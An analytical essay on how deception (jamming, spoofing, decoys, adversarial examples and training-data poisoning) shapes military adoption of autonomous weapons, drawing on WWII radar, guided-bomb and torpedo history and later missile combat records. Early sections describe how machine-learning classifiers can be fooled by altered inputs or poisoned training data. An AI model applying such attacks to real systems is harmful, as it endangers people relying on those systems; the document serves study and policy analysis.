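# How vulnerability to deception shapes military adoption of autonomous systems

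## How autonomous weapons can be deceived, and why that might affect their adoption

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Such weapons predate the current interest in artificial intelligence (AI). Israel's Harpy, a drone that finds enemy radars by their emissions and destroys them, dates from the early 1990s and arguably fits the definition, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) points out. Newer designs can use cameras and trained computer models to look for tanks, trucks or ships. Like the Harpy, they act on what their sensors pick up, which an enemy can manipulate by hiding, imitating or repainting objects, or by transmitting false signals.

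When armed forces decide what to buy, they know that autonomous weapons can be deceived. This might make them hold back, hurry, or buy something different from what they first planned. The likely response depends a good deal on how the deception works.

### From sensor to action

*Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a Georgetown University primer for policymakers, describes a machine-learning system as a chain that starts with inputs from sensors such as a camera or a radar. One or more models interpret the inputs, and further software turns the interpretations into a decision, which leads to an action. In a weapon, the most important model is often a classifier, which is trained to assign what a sensor detects to a category, such as truck or tank. A seeker is the sensor and logic that a missile, torpedo or drone uses to find and follow its target. Terminal guidance is the steering in the last part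 of the flight, as the weapon closes on its target.

An autonomous weapon's vulnerability to deception begins in training, before any battle. Software adjusts the model's internal settings until its answers match a set of example data, and the model learns whatever patterns the data contain, including unwanted ones. Waltzman and Szayna (2019), in *First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, see the root problem as operators' inability to be sure what a system has learned, even when they know what they meant it to learn. A model also becomes less reliable when its input is out of distribution, meaning unlike its training data, as it often is in war. Kunertova (2026), in *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, observes that military models mostly train on synthetic data or data from earlier conflicts, which may be a poor match for the current one.

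The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes people's role in an attack with the usual shorthand of a human in, on or out of the loop. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, and the US calls it semi-autonomous. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects targets itself while an operator watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it operates without that supervision.

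The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. A missile that steers itself to a ship is semi-autonomous if an operator chose the ship. The operator may also choose a specific group of targets, such as one particular formation of tanks. A weapon set to attack any tank of a given model selects its own targets, so it is autonomous whether or not someone supervises it.

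Which category a weapon falls into depends partly on policy. The American company Anduril builds a drone, the Altius, that can recognise targets and carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each attack, according to Just Security. Different settings and orders could move the same drone into another category. Human control is therefore one of the things an armed force can adjust when it worries about deception.

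### Where each kind of deception strikes

Jamming means flooding a radio link, navigation signal or radar with noise to make it unusable. It attacks the connections that feed the chain, including the one between the weapon and its operator. A pilot steering a drone by its video feed sees the picture break up, and the drone flies on without guidance. Strictly speaking, jamming deprives the victim of information rather than deceiving them, but it is included here because it is a leading reason to let a drone guide itself.

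Spoofing attacks a sensor by sending it a false signal that it accepts as real. A drone that accepts a counterfeit satellite-navigation signal may miscalculate its position by several kilometres and turn the wrong way, even though all its equipment is working.

A decoy, such as an inflatable tank, is an object or signal designed to make the enemy mistake it for a real target. An inflatable tank can fool an autonomous weapon even when the camera and, in a sense, the classifier are working, because it does look like a tank. It can fool people for the same reason. A better classifier helps only if some sensor on the weapon records a difference between the decoy and a real tank, such as a difference in heat.

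Adversarial examples are a narrower form of deception that attacks the classifier itself. They are inputs that someone has deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies them. Lohn made a series of changes, too slight for a person to notice easily, to a photograph of a university building. A common image-recognition model had labelled the original a castle with 85.8% confidence, but it labelled the altered version a triceratops with 99.9% confidence. Altering a physical scene can also work. In 2019 the Chinese company Tencent showed that it could make a Tesla veer by attacking the car's machine-learning components.

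NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines data poisoning as an attack in which the adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Lohn imagines a manufacturing company whose automatic ordering system uses past monthly demand to decide how many parts to send to each factory. An enemy alters the records so that whenever more than 10,000 screws go to Kazakhstan, the system halves the next month's shipment of tank oil to Syria. The enemy can then cut the oil shipment by sending enough screws to Kazakhstan. The equivalent in a weapon would be a classifier that had learned to overlook vehicles with a certain marking.

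An error at any of these points can carry through to the decision. Waltzman and Szayna imagine an American tank brigade whose new vision system mistakes grenade flashes for cannon fire, leading the crews to shoot at their own side two miles away and kill six soldiers. The scenario is a good warning about machines, but it is based on a real event in which the tanks had no computer vision, which suggests that crews can also make such mistakes unaided.

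Attacks on machine learning pose a problem for buyers because they are hard to prevent and hard to fix. The attacker often needs no access to the weapon and only has to show it something misleading. Patching, the usual remedy for faulty software, often does not work, as Lohn notes, because the weakness lies in what the model has learned rather than in any single line of code. NIST adds that the widely used machine-learning algorithms have no proof of security. Engineers adopt defences because they seem to work, but a new attack may defeat them.

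The most promising protection comes from the system around the model. Sensor fusion combines several kinds of sensor so that fooling one is not enough. In Lohn's example, a self-driving car whose camera misreads a stop sign as a 45 mph limit may still stop if its radar or laser detects crossing traffic. A person who notices something odd can also catch the error. Neither safeguard is guaranteed to work, because an attacker may fool several sensors at once or find the one component on which all the others depend.

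Manipulability is how easily an adversary can make a system perceive or do the wrong thing. Counter-AI refers to measures meant to deceive, degrade or disable an opponent's AI systems. Kunertova doubts that the weaknesses differ in kind from existing cyber risks, and judges that people remain the most vulnerable element. On that view, the change is in how much depends on the system once an armed force relies on it.

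### Three expectations about adoption

One expectation is that vulnerability slows adoption, because commanders distrust a weapon that an enemy might mislead or turn against them, and testers need time to find out how it behaves against someone trying to fool it. Waltzman and Szayna wanted the Pentagon to work out how to manage these weaknesses before it developed and deployed such systems. American rules already slow adoption in some ways. The 2023 directive requires realistic testing against adaptive adversaries who use countermeasures. A weapon that has already passed senior review may need another review if the countermeasures planners expect change substantially.

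Politics can add to the delay. Gallego (2026), a United States senator, wrote to the defense secretary in June 2026 after a presidential memorandum ordered an update of the directive within 90 days. The senator feared that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into killing friendly troops or a host country's civilians, in order to make the host restrict American bases or overflight.

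Still, the directive does not require the military to forgo autonomous weapons because they might be deceived. It lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure, but defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still carrying out the mission. It explicitly rules out interpreting this as a demand for the safest possible weapon, which would never attack anything. It also allows the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need.

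Vulnerability could instead speed adoption, because older systems are vulnerable too. A remotely piloted drone needs its radio link, and a drone that steers by satellite needs the satellite signal. According to the Congressional Research Service, the expected benefit of autonomous weapons is that they can operate where communications are degraded or denied, a problem that jamming in Ukraine has made familiar. Kunertova describes one solution, a drone that works out its position without GPS by comparing its camera's view of the ground with stored satellite images. Rivalry adds pressure, because if one side fixes its weaknesses and fields the improved systems, the other has less time to wait for a perfect one. American officials have said that they may be compelled to develop autonomous weapons if competitors do.

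However, a country may adopt autonomous weapons quickly because they are cheap or because it is short of soldiers. The United States, for example, is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command, due to reach initial capability by October 2027. The command's mission, as quoted in Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, is about building affordable unmanned systems at scale and "winning the cost exchange", and does not mention jamming or decoys. To support the idea that vulnerability speeds adoption, the evidence has to connect the purchase to the weakness of earlier systems.

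Vulnerability to deception may also mostly change what armed forces adopt. They might add sensors, so that a decoy has to resemble the real target in several ways at once, or buy weapons so cheap that losing many of them to decoys hardly matters. These approaches conflict because shielding and hardening add cost and weight and reduce endurance. Kunertova therefore expects the trend towards cheaper warfare to make protection harder to fit.

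Human control could also increase or decrease. An operator who checks each target may catch a decoy that the classifier missed, which is a reason to keep a person in the loop. But the operator needs a link that the enemy can jam, so there is also a reason to let the weapon finish the attack alone. One compromise is for the operator to select the target and the weapon to handle terminal guidance after the link is lost. This would give the weapon more autonomy in flight but not in choosing targets, a change that a simple count of "autonomous weapons" would not show.

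All three can be true at once. A ministry might delay one design, rush another into service because of jamming, and add a second sensor to both.

### When a weapon that an enemy can fool is still worth buying

An autonomous weapon that an enemy can fool is still worth buying if it performs better than the alternative under the same enemy action. Much of the debate about deception is only about whether an enemy can fool the new weapon. The enemy nearly always can, so this alone does little to help a military decide whether to buy it.

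Suppose that, when the enemy jams them, a remotely piloted drone hits its target 10% of the time and a self-guided drone hits 30% of the time. If enemy decoys then draw a third of the self-guided drone's attacks, its hit rate falls to 20%. Although the decoys work, a buyer would still prefer the self-guided drone because it hits twice as often as the piloted one.

Let *p* be the self-guided drone's hit rate without decoys, *d* the share of its attacks that decoys draw, and *q* the piloted drone's hit rate against the same enemy. The self-guided drone does better as long as *p*(1 − *d*) is greater than *q*. With the numbers above, decoys would have to draw more than two thirds of the attacks for the piloted drone to do better. At hit rates of 20% for the self-guided drone and 10% for the piloted one, the self-guided drone gives more hits for the money as long as it costs less than twice as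 much.

The result depends heavily on what the enemy does. Suppose that the piloted drone hits 50% of the time when nobody jams it (also an invented figure), and that decoys never fool its pilot. Its average hit rate is then higher than the self-guided drone's 20% unless the enemy jams more than three quarters of its flights. An armed force that expects a weak opponent or only occasional jamming could sensibly stay with pilots, while one that faces constant jamming would give them up. Once drones stop depending on radio, however, the enemy gains less from jamming and more from decoys, so the relevant comparison is between hit rates after the enemy has adapted.

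This calculation counts only hits and misses, so it treats an attack on a decoy as a wasted shot. But a deception that sends the weapon into friendly troops or a crowded street does far more harm than a wasted shot, and this risk is the strongest argument for slowing adoption. If one in a hundred attacks by the self-guided drone ended that way, and none by the piloted drone did, the buyer would have to weigh ten extra hits against one such disaster. The calculation can't settle which matters more, and governments will reach different answers.

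### Deterrence and stability

Deception may also affect whether a war starts. A state can discourage an attack by convincing the attacker that it will fail (deterrence by denial) or by threatening retaliation (deterrence by punishment). The ability to fool an enemy's weapons fits denial more naturally, since an attacker who expects its drones to chase decoys has less to gain. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability means that neither side is driven to build more or deploy sooner because of what the other builds.

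The evidence on deception and the adoption of autonomous weapons is uneven. Archives from the Second World War show how governments made adoption decisions whose outcomes are now known, but the machines involved were much simpler. Combat records and the war in Ukraine show how weapons perform against real enemies, while controlled tests isolate single causes under conditions that differ from combat. Wargames and surveys record what people say they would do, which can be partly checked against official documents and purchases. Most of the work on deterrence and arms races is theoretical.

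## Archival history: radar, homing weapons and their countermeasures in the Second World War

Radar, guided bombs, homing torpedoes and proximity fuzes all came into wide use during the Second World War. Each acted on radio or sound signals that an enemy could imitate or drown out, though none used a trained model. The records show, often to the day, when each side learned of a weakness and what it did next. The homing torpedo comes closest to an autonomous weapon, because after launch it steered itself towards the loudest noise it could detect.

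### Window

Engineers expected countermeasures to radar from the start. Robert Watson-Watt's February 1935 paper proposing radar to the British Air Ministry also explained how an enemy's radar could be countered, according to the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 28* (2003). Britain built its chain of radar stations even though radar could be countered.

A radar sends out radio pulses and locates aircraft by their echoes. A strip of metal foil also returns an echo, because the radio wave drives an electric current along the metal, and the current radiates its own wave. The current is strongest when the strip is about half a wavelength long, because the current then runs back and forth in time with the wave. Würzburg, the German radar that aimed anti-aircraft guns, worked at about 560 MHz, a wavelength of 53.6 cm, so strips just under 27 cm long worked best against it.

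Averaged over all orientations, a half-wave strip has a radar cross-section of about 0.15λ², where λ is the wavelength. At Würzburg's wavelength, this is about 0.043 square metres. A bundle of 2,000 strips that spread out without clumping therefore has a cross-section of about 86 square metres, comparable to that of a heavy bomber.

Early British experiments used large sheets of foil whose size was unrelated to the radar's wavelength. At Harvard's Radio Research Laboratory, which developed American jammers, L. J. Chu calculated how foil of different shapes reflects radio waves. The astronomer Fred Whipple saw from the results that a given weight of foil works best as thin strips that resonate at the radar's frequency. British tests confirmed this, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) stockpiled strips cut for the Würzburg radar (Price, 1985, *The Evolution of Electronic Warfare Equipment and Techniques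 in the USA*).

By 1942 Britain, Germany and the United States had all tested foil strips and found that they made it almost impossible for precision radars operating between about 200 and 600 MHz to track aircraft. Hermann Göring, head of the German air force, personally banned further tests of Düppel, the German name for the strips. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, let tests of "Window", the British name, continue under strict secrecy. The US Navy stopped the American tests and put armed marines around the test aircraft. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* explains that Britain and Germany each held back for fear that the other would copy the idea, although both already had it. Neither side had to threaten the other for this restraint to occur, which matters for deterrence.

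Churchill's War Cabinet approved the use of Window, strips dropped from aircraft to confuse radar, on 15 July 1943, according to the History Learning Site. By that summer the RAF's bomber losses were barely sustainable, and the Luftwaffe had far fewer bombers with which to exploit a copy of Window. A squadron history, *The Introduction of Window*, says it was important to use the strips widely before Germany found a countermeasure. The RAF had reason to expect one soon. When it began jamming German early-warning radars and fighter radio in December 1942, its losses at first fell by about a third, but by January one of the radars had moved to a new frequency.

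On the night of 24–25 July, 791 bombers attacked Hamburg, each dropping a bundle of 2,000 strips every minute. TracesOfWar's *Now it can be told* estimates that if each bundle gave an echo for 15 minutes, German screens would have shown the equivalent of 12,000 aircraft. A radar station on Heligoland reported "so many point-targets looking like aircraft, either stationary or slow moving". The RAF lost 12 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on its earlier raids on the city. The loss rate rose to about 4% by the fourth raid, on 2–3 August, although a thunderstorm caused some of those losses.

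The Luftwaffe changed its tactics first. Until then, a controller on the ground had followed one bomber and one night fighter by radar and talked the fighter into position. Window disrupted both the ground radars and the fighters' own Lichtenstein radars, so the Luftwaffe abandoned this system and relied more on "Wild Boar", in which single-engined fighters hunted by eye over the target, and "Tame Boar", which brought freelance night fighters into contact with the bombers on their way in and out. The Government of Canada's *Into the Electronic Age, Hamburg and After* describes a crew that tried Wild Boar over Berlin and spotted a Stirling bomber below them against the light of the raid. The crew's radar operator credited that night's success to the method rather than to radar.

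Engineers then modified the radars to distinguish bombers from foil. The Würzlaus modification relied on their difference in speed, since foil only drifts with the wind. An object approaching at speed *v* shifts the frequency of its echo by 2*v*/λ, where λ is the radar's wavelength. For Würzburg, this shift is about 370 Hz for a bomber approaching at 100 metres per second and 37 Hz for foil drifting at 10 metres per second. Another modification, Nürnberg, let the operator listen through headphones for the flutter that propellers add to an aircraft's echo, which is absent from the echo of foil.

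Germany had started on these fixes before the attack. According to a German timeline from about December 1943, reproduced in *Düppel considerations*, the air ministry called for immediate work against foil in October 1942, and a test centre recommended the Doppler technique in January 1943. Göring's ban evidently didn't stop defensive work. Engineers demonstrated a version of Würzlaus on 10 August 1943, just over two weeks after the Hamburg raid, and an improved version together with Nürnberg on 11 September. According to Price, both were in large-scale use by November.

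Enough foil could still swamp both fixes, and the American Eighth Air Force increased its drops from 40 tons in February 1944 to 355 tons in May. Würzlaus also worked badly with Wismar, a modification that let Würzburg change frequency to escape electronic jamming. After each change of frequency, the crew had to spend considerable time readjusting Würzlaus, which weakened the defence against foil.

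By the spring of 1944, the Luftwaffe had largely replaced the Lichtenstein radar in its night fighters with a new one, SN-2, which worked at around 90 MHz. The strips that the RAF was dropping did not affect SN-2, and Allied intelligence took months to notice it. Meanwhile, the Americans had shipped a 170-ton jammer called Tuba to England to jam Lichtenstein, but by the time it was ready, few front-line German fighters still carried that radar.

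The British fear that Germany would copy their use of foil also came true, though on a small scale. German bombers were dropping foil in the Mediterranean by the first week of August 1943. On 5 September, foil dropped during a raid on Bizerte, Tunisia, made the American searchlight radars along the coast almost useless. But the Germans rarely sent more than twenty bombers at a time, and Allied night fighters kept shooting them down. At Anzio, Italy, in early 1944, German foil and jamming again defeated the older American radars, and the Americans brought in twenty microwave sets that neither could affect. According to Ghost Bombers, a German air corps reported after raids on London that winter that British night fighters had chased one another, but that anti-aircraft fire had been well aimed.

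The number of aircraft that such measures saved is hard to estimate. On the first four American raids with Carpet, an electronic jammer used against Würzburg radar, the two bomber groups that carried it had a loss rate of 7.5%, compared with 12.6% for the rest. Price finds the gap surprising, since fighters were causing about two thirds of bomber losses and Carpet did nothing against fighters. Some of the difference may therefore come from chance or from where the two groups flew.

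### Radio-guided bombs

Germany's two guided bombs, the rocket-boosted Hs 293 and the armour-piercing Fritz X, used the same radio-control system (Cox, *Fritz X*, 2018). A crewman in the bomber steered the bomb with a small joystick while watching a light in its tail. The radio link was the weak point, much as it is for a remotely piloted drone.

The bomb's designers seem to have expected jamming. Its antenna picked up signals from the bomber above better than signals from ships below, according to C.I.C. (1945), a US Navy magazine. The Allies were less well prepared. British intelligence had received reports of such a bomb from 1941, but Naval Gazing's *German Guided Bombs Part 4* describes an early warning that the British disregarded because it seemed too good to be true.

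The bombs first struck in late August 1943, against British anti-submarine ships in the Bay of Biscay. On 9 September two Fritz X bombs sank the Italian battleship *Roma* on its way to surrender to the Allies. During the landings at Salerno that month, Allied officers estimated that nearly half of the guided bombs hit or caused damage with a near miss. The first jamming effort targeted frequencies around 20 MHz, the wrong part of the spectrum. C.I.C. remarks that the jamming seemed to improve morale without affecting the bombs' accuracy.

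The US Navy then fitted two destroyer escorts with receivers and recording equipment and sent them to a convoy route that the Luftwaffe often attacked. On 6 November they picked up the control signals between 48 and 50 MHz. They rebuilt their jammers and used them on 26 November, three months after the first attacks. Observers on deck saw several bombs go out of control. But the ships could not jam every channel at once, and a bomb sank the troopship *Rohna* with heavy loss of life.

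Jamming remained difficult even after the Navy found the frequency. A bomb usually fell for less than a minute, and in that time the operator had to match the frequency and one of the tones that carried the steering commands. The Navy trained its operators to do this within fifteen seconds. More powerful jammers arrived for the Anzio landings in January 1944, and from that spring specially equipped ships escorted every important Mediterranean convoy. C.I.C. reports that guided bombs hit no ship in those convoys. When the Allies landed in southern France in August, about twenty bombs produced one hit.

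The fall from nearly 50% to about 5% overstates what jamming achieved, because the Allies had also gained control of the air. Price considers fighter cover the main reason the bombs did not do more damage in late 1943, and the jammers a useful last defence. The account in C.I.C. may also be biased, because it was a navy magazine covering a navy success.

Germany kept using the bombs for almost nine months after the Allies first jammed them on the right frequency. American operators watched for a change of frequency but never found one. The Luftwaffe stopped using the bombs after 19 August 1944, and C.I.C. lists vulnerability to jamming as only one of the probable reasons. The Luftwaffe was also losing the aircraft and airspace it needed to deliver any bomb.

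### The homing torpedo and the towed noise-maker

The German navy's T5 torpedo was designed mainly to hit the warships that protected convoys. The version the Allies later captured had two underwater microphones in its nose, angled 30 degrees to either side. When one picked up a ship's noise slightly more strongly than the other, the rudder swung to that side. Because the torpedo might home in on the submarine that fired it, its designers kept the microphones from steering it for the first 500 metres.

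The Allies started making a decoy for the German acoustic torpedo before they encountered it. By early 1943 they had intelligence that the torpedo was in production, and their navies already towed noise-makers to set off acoustic mines. In the standard type, water flowing between two parallel steel bars made them knock together. An American version was in production by July 1943, according to a wartime US Navy analysis, *Countermeasures to the German Acoustic Torpedo*. German submarines first used the torpedo on 20–22 September, when they attacked two Atlantic convoys and sank three escorts and six merchant ships. By the end of the year, escorts were towing one or two noise-makers about 200 yards behind them.

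Analysts worried that a torpedo coming from behind might pass over the decoy and then home in on the ship. The ship would be straight ahead, while the decoy would be behind the torpedo, where its microphones detected almost no sound. The British therefore towed two noise-makers side by side, so that the second could draw the torpedo away again. That equipment was cumbersome, and the Americans decided that one louder device was enough.

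In June 1944 the US Navy captured a submarine carrying two of the torpedoes. Measurements showed that their microphones were even less sensitive to the rear than the Americans had assumed, which suggested that one decoy might not be enough. Yet in twenty test runs that October, a single decoy gave good protection unless the shot came from almost straight ahead. The torpedoes swerved so widely that they never passed directly over the decoy. Engineers discovered only after the war that a flaw in the torpedo had made the decoy work better than planned. The torpedo needed a difference of 2–3 decibels between its two sides to turn towards ordinary ship noise, but it could need more than 12 to turn towards the sharp clatter of the decoy's bars.

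Towing the decoy also limited a ship's speed and turning, interfered with its sonar and helped submarines detect the ship from further away.

By the end of the war, the US Navy had counted 51 probable hits by the torpedo, 40 of them on ships that probably had no countermeasure in use and seven on ships towing a noise-maker. These counts don't give the decoy's success rate, because the Allies had no record of most of the torpedoes that missed. The German navy kept data on each torpedo fired by submarines that returned to report, but the American analysts did not yet have the complete records. NavWeaps says about 640 were used, which would mean a hit rate of about 8%. WW2DB gives more than 700 fired and 77 ships lost, or about 11%. In both cases, the misses include duds and bad shots as well as decoyed torpedoes.

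The German navy was slow to recognize how poorly the torpedo performed. After the first convoy battle, the navy claimed in an order that twelve escorts had been sunk, four times the real number. Submarines had to dive deep after firing, so their crews could not see the result and often mistook a premature explosion for a hit. Admiral Dönitz, the navy's commander, began to have doubts only in the spring of 1944. The navy then reportedly told crews not to fire at a ship towing a noise-maker unless they were almost directly behind it. Engineers also developed the T11, an improved version less affected by noise-makers, according to NavWeaps.

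### The proximity fuze

A proximity fuze is a small radio set in the nose of a shell. It detects its own signal reflected from a nearby aircraft and sets off the shell, so the shell doesn't need to hit the target. The US Navy began shipping fuzed shells to the Pacific in late 1942, and the cruiser USS *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with them on 5 January 1943, according to NavWeaps.

Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, asked Winfield Salisbury, the engineer who also built Tuba, to try to jam the fuze. The fuze's chief developer, Merle Tuve, insisted that this was impossible. Within two weeks Salisbury had a transmitter that set the shells off about 4,000 feet from their targets instead of 40. Bush kept the result even more secret than the fuze itself because he believed that the armed forces would never use the fuze if they knew how easily an enemy could defeat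 it, according to WW2DB's *VT fuze file photo*.

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint British and American command, banned the use of proximity-fuzed weapons wherever the enemy could recover one, as Allen recounts for Warfare History Network. They did so mainly because General Henry Arnold and other leaders of the US Army Air Forces worried that an enemy would capture the fuze and use it against Allied aircraft.

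The ban largely limited the fuze to places where unexploded shells would fall into the sea, such as the English coast, where British gunners used it against V-1 flying bombs in 1944. The share of V-1s destroyed while crossing the coastal gun belt rose from 17% to 74% over the campaign, according to an account quoted in the forum thread *Could proximity fuses have halted the bomber offensive against Germany in 1944?*. The gunners also received better radar that summer, so the increase was not due to the fuze alone.

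Field artillery in Europe first fired the fuze in December 1944, almost two years after the *Helena*'s success. Germany does not appear to have fielded a jammer against it before surrendering five months later, so the Allies' response to jamming was never tested in combat. American laboratories were still testing jamming against fuzed shells in the last months of the war.

### Fear of copying and the response to being fooled

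The fear that delayed Window and limited the fuze was mainly that the enemy would copy them. None of the four cases clearly shows a commander refusing a weapon because an enemy could fool it. Britain and Germany both deployed radar despite knowing that foil could blind it, and Germany fielded a radio-guided bomb with some built-in protection against jamming. Bush's secrecy is the best evidence that vulnerability could have slowed adoption, but it shows only what one well-placed official expected the armed forces to do, since they never got the chance to decide.

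When an enemy fooled a device, militaries usually modified it, replaced it with a better one or changed how crews used it. How long this took depended heavily on whether the work had already begun. Germany could demonstrate a fix for Würzburg within weeks because it had ordered the research nine months before Hamburg. The Allies had to identify the guided bomb's frequency first, and needed three months to jam it at all. Germany was slower still to respond to its torpedo's failures, because its navy did not realise how frequent they were. Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, conclude similarly from Price's later work that noticing and replacing a defeated system quickly mattered most.

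A force may want to fix its equipment and still fail, as Japan did in 1945. After heavy American jamming began in April, the Japanese army and navy each started a programme to let their radars change frequency. By the surrender in August, the army's had only just begun and the navy's had stalled over design problems. Germany had got its fixes for the Würzburg radar into wide use in about the same length of time, but Japan was short of factories and researchers, and its two services barely cooperated.

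This record probably makes modification look more common than it was. Historians know about Würzlaus because Germany built it in large numbers and the Allies studied it after the war. A weapon that an official rejected on paper because it was too easy to jam might have left only a memo, or nothing. Price's history also draws heavily on interviews with people who built countermeasures, and the Association of Old Crows, a society of electronic-warfare specialists, funded the research.

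Price does describe some failures, including an American missile meant to home on enemy radars. In tests, reflections from the sea made the radar seem much larger than it was, and the missile could not measure its range accurately enough. Engineers had not solved the problem by the time the war ended. Part of Price's account comes from an interview with one of the engineers decades later, and similar projects may have had nobody to describe them.

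The war also gave forces reason to modify vulnerable systems rather than abandon them. Germany could not defend its cities at night without radar, and aiming guns with a partly blinded Würzburg was still better than aiming them by sound. A peacetime defence ministry may be more willing to cancel a vulnerable weapon than any of these wartime forces were, because it can do so before anyone depends on the weapon.

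## Combat records: how often guided missiles were fooled, and what buyers did next

After 1945 governments bought most of their guided weapons in peacetime and could judge them by results from recent wars. Between 1967 and 1999 armed forces fired guided weapons at ships, aircraft and vehicles whose crews could respond with jammers, flares, dummies and chaff, the later name for the foil strips dropped over Hamburg. In almost every case a person chose the target, so the Pentagon would now call these weapons semi-autonomous. But near the end of its flight a homing missile has to distinguish a real target from a false one without human help, as a self-guided drone does.

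### Anti-ship missiles

On 21 October 1967 Egyptian boats near Port Said fired four Soviet-made Styx missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Eilat*. Three hit, killing 47 of the 250 crew. The attack surprised the crew, who never used the ship's guns. Four years later Indian boats fired seven Styx missiles in a surprise attack on Karachi, and six hit.

A Styx missile turns on a small radar near the end of its flight and steers towards a strong echo, so chaff and jamming can both mislead it. By October 1973 Israel had replaced its large ships with small missile boats that carried chaff and jammers. Off the Syrian port of Latakia, Syrian boats fired eight Styx missiles at five of these boats, and chaff drew all eight away. Over the whole war, Egypt and Syria fired at least 47 Styx missiles and hit nothing, while Israel fired 50 of its Gabriel missiles and scored 19 hits on enemy vessels.

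Chaff and jamming probably do not explain all 47 misses. The Soviet Union designed the Styx for much larger ships. When Egypt fired four at an Israeli fishing boat in 1970, none hit it, although a near miss sank it. In one of the 1973 battles, the Egyptian crews also fired from near maximum range and immediately fled.

In the Falklands War of 1982, a successful deception diverted two missiles from one ship to another. On 25 May, two Argentine jets each fired an Exocet missile at the frigate HMS *Ambuscade*. The crew launched chaff, which drew both missiles away. Once past the chaff cloud, their seekers locked onto a ship the pilots had not selected, the *Atlantic Conveyor*, a merchant ship converted to carry helicopters and jump jets. Both missiles hit, and twelve people died.

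These incidents come from *An Analysis of the Historical Effectiveness of Anti-Ship Cruise Missiles* (Schulte, 1994), a thesis by a US Navy lieutenant who tried to trace every such missile fired in combat up to 1992. Schulte sorted the targets into "defenseless" ships, mostly merchants; "defendable" ships, whose crews could have resisted but did not; and "defended" ships, whose crews resisted. The last two rows of the table below split the defended group by war.

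| Target | Missiles fired | Hits | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenseless | 63 | 57.5 | 91% |
| Defendable | 38 | 26 | 68% |
| Defended | 121 | 32 | 26% |
| Defended, October 1973 only | 97 | 19 | 20% |
| Defended, all other clashes | 24 | 13 | 54% |

(The half hit is the fishing boat.)

Schulte credits most of the fall in hit rate from 68% to 26% to "soft kill", meaning chaff, jamming, decoys and manoeuvre, because there was only one confirmed case of a crew shooting a missile down. The fall implies that defences prevented about 61% of the hits that would otherwise have occurred. Without the 1973 war, that share drops to about 21%, an estimate based on only 24 missiles. If each missile had been an independent trial, the true hit rate could lie anywhere from about 35% to 72%, but missiles fired in salvos at the same ship are not independent.

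For the same reason, Schulte's conclusion that the trend favoured the missile is hard to accept. The hit rate against defended ships rose to 45% in the later incidents, but that was nine hits from 20 missiles, and five of the nine were on a single Iranian patrol boat in 1988.

Schulte's counting also hides some effects of deception. The thesis reports that soft-kill measures defeated every salvo they were used against, including the two missiles that then hit the *Atlantic Conveyor*. Those missiles appear twice in the data, as two misses against a defended ship and two hits on a defendable one. In 1973 Syrian boats hid behind merchant ships and darted out to fire, and four Gabriels hit the merchant ships. Schulte counts these as four hits on defenseless targets, although the merchant ships had worked as decoys for the Syrians.

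Many crews never used the defences they had. In 1987 an Iraqi pilot mistook the frigate USS *Stark* for an Iranian warship and hit it with two Exocets, killing 37 sailors. The ship had equipment to counter the missiles, but the crew didn't use it, which Schulte blames on inattention and complacency. HMS *Sheffield*, lost in the Falklands, took no countermeasures either. A buyer in the 1980s could reasonably expect many targets not to defend themselves. The extreme case was Iraq's war on tankers in the Persian Gulf, where 52 of 53 Exocets reportedly hit up to 1984.

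The Center for Maritime Strategy, an American research institute, adds that none of these battles was between leading naval powers and most of the missiles and defences were designed between the 1950s and the 1970s.

The purchasing record is clearer than the hit rates. Before 1967, a US Navy built around aircraft carriers had little interest in an anti-ship missile for its surface ships, according to CIMSEC's *The Politics of Naval Innovation*. Rival branches of the navy objected to it for reasons unrelated to decoys. The sinking of the *Eilat* changed minds, and the navy later developed the Harpoon. The failure of the Styx in 1973 did not discourage buyers to a comparable degree. Iraq was still firing Silkworms, Chinese descendants of the Styx, in 1991. By 1994, Schulte notes, 66 countries owned anti-ship cruise missiles.

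During one of those Iraqi attacks, chaff fooled a fully autonomous weapon, the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that can find and fire at incoming missiles by itself. The battleship USS *Missouri* launched chaff against a Silkworm, and a Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett*, set to automatic, fired at the chaff and hit the *Missouri* with several rounds. Nobody was hurt, and the US Navy kept buying Phalanx.

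### Surface-to-air missiles over Vietnam and Lebanon

North Vietnam's main anti-aircraft missile, the Soviet SA-2, was steered from the ground and had no seeker. A radar followed both the missile and the aircraft, and the crew's equipment sent steering commands by radio. Jamming could hide the aircraft's exact position, so that the missile exploded too far away. Early in the war few American aircraft carried jammers, and Dickson, in *Electronic Warfare in Vietnam*, judges that the United States never protected its aircraft adequately. By 1972, though, all strike aircraft over the North had jamming pods, and others flew ahead to lay chaff.

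The usual measure is the number of missiles fired for each aircraft lost. *US Aircraft Losses over Vietnam*, a defence forum post by Izzy1, gives figures that work out at about 18 in 1965, 63 in 1966, 33 in 1967, 107 in 1968 and 87 in 1972. The missile clearly did worse at the end than at the beginning, but it did better in 1967 than in 1966, even though jamming was spreading. The post cites no source, and its percentage for 1966 does not match its totals. It also lists 141 losses for 1965–68, whereas *"Dance with death" in Vietnam War* (2012) puts the number at 115–128 up to April 1968, from 5,366–6,037 missiles, or roughly one aircraft for every 47 missiles.

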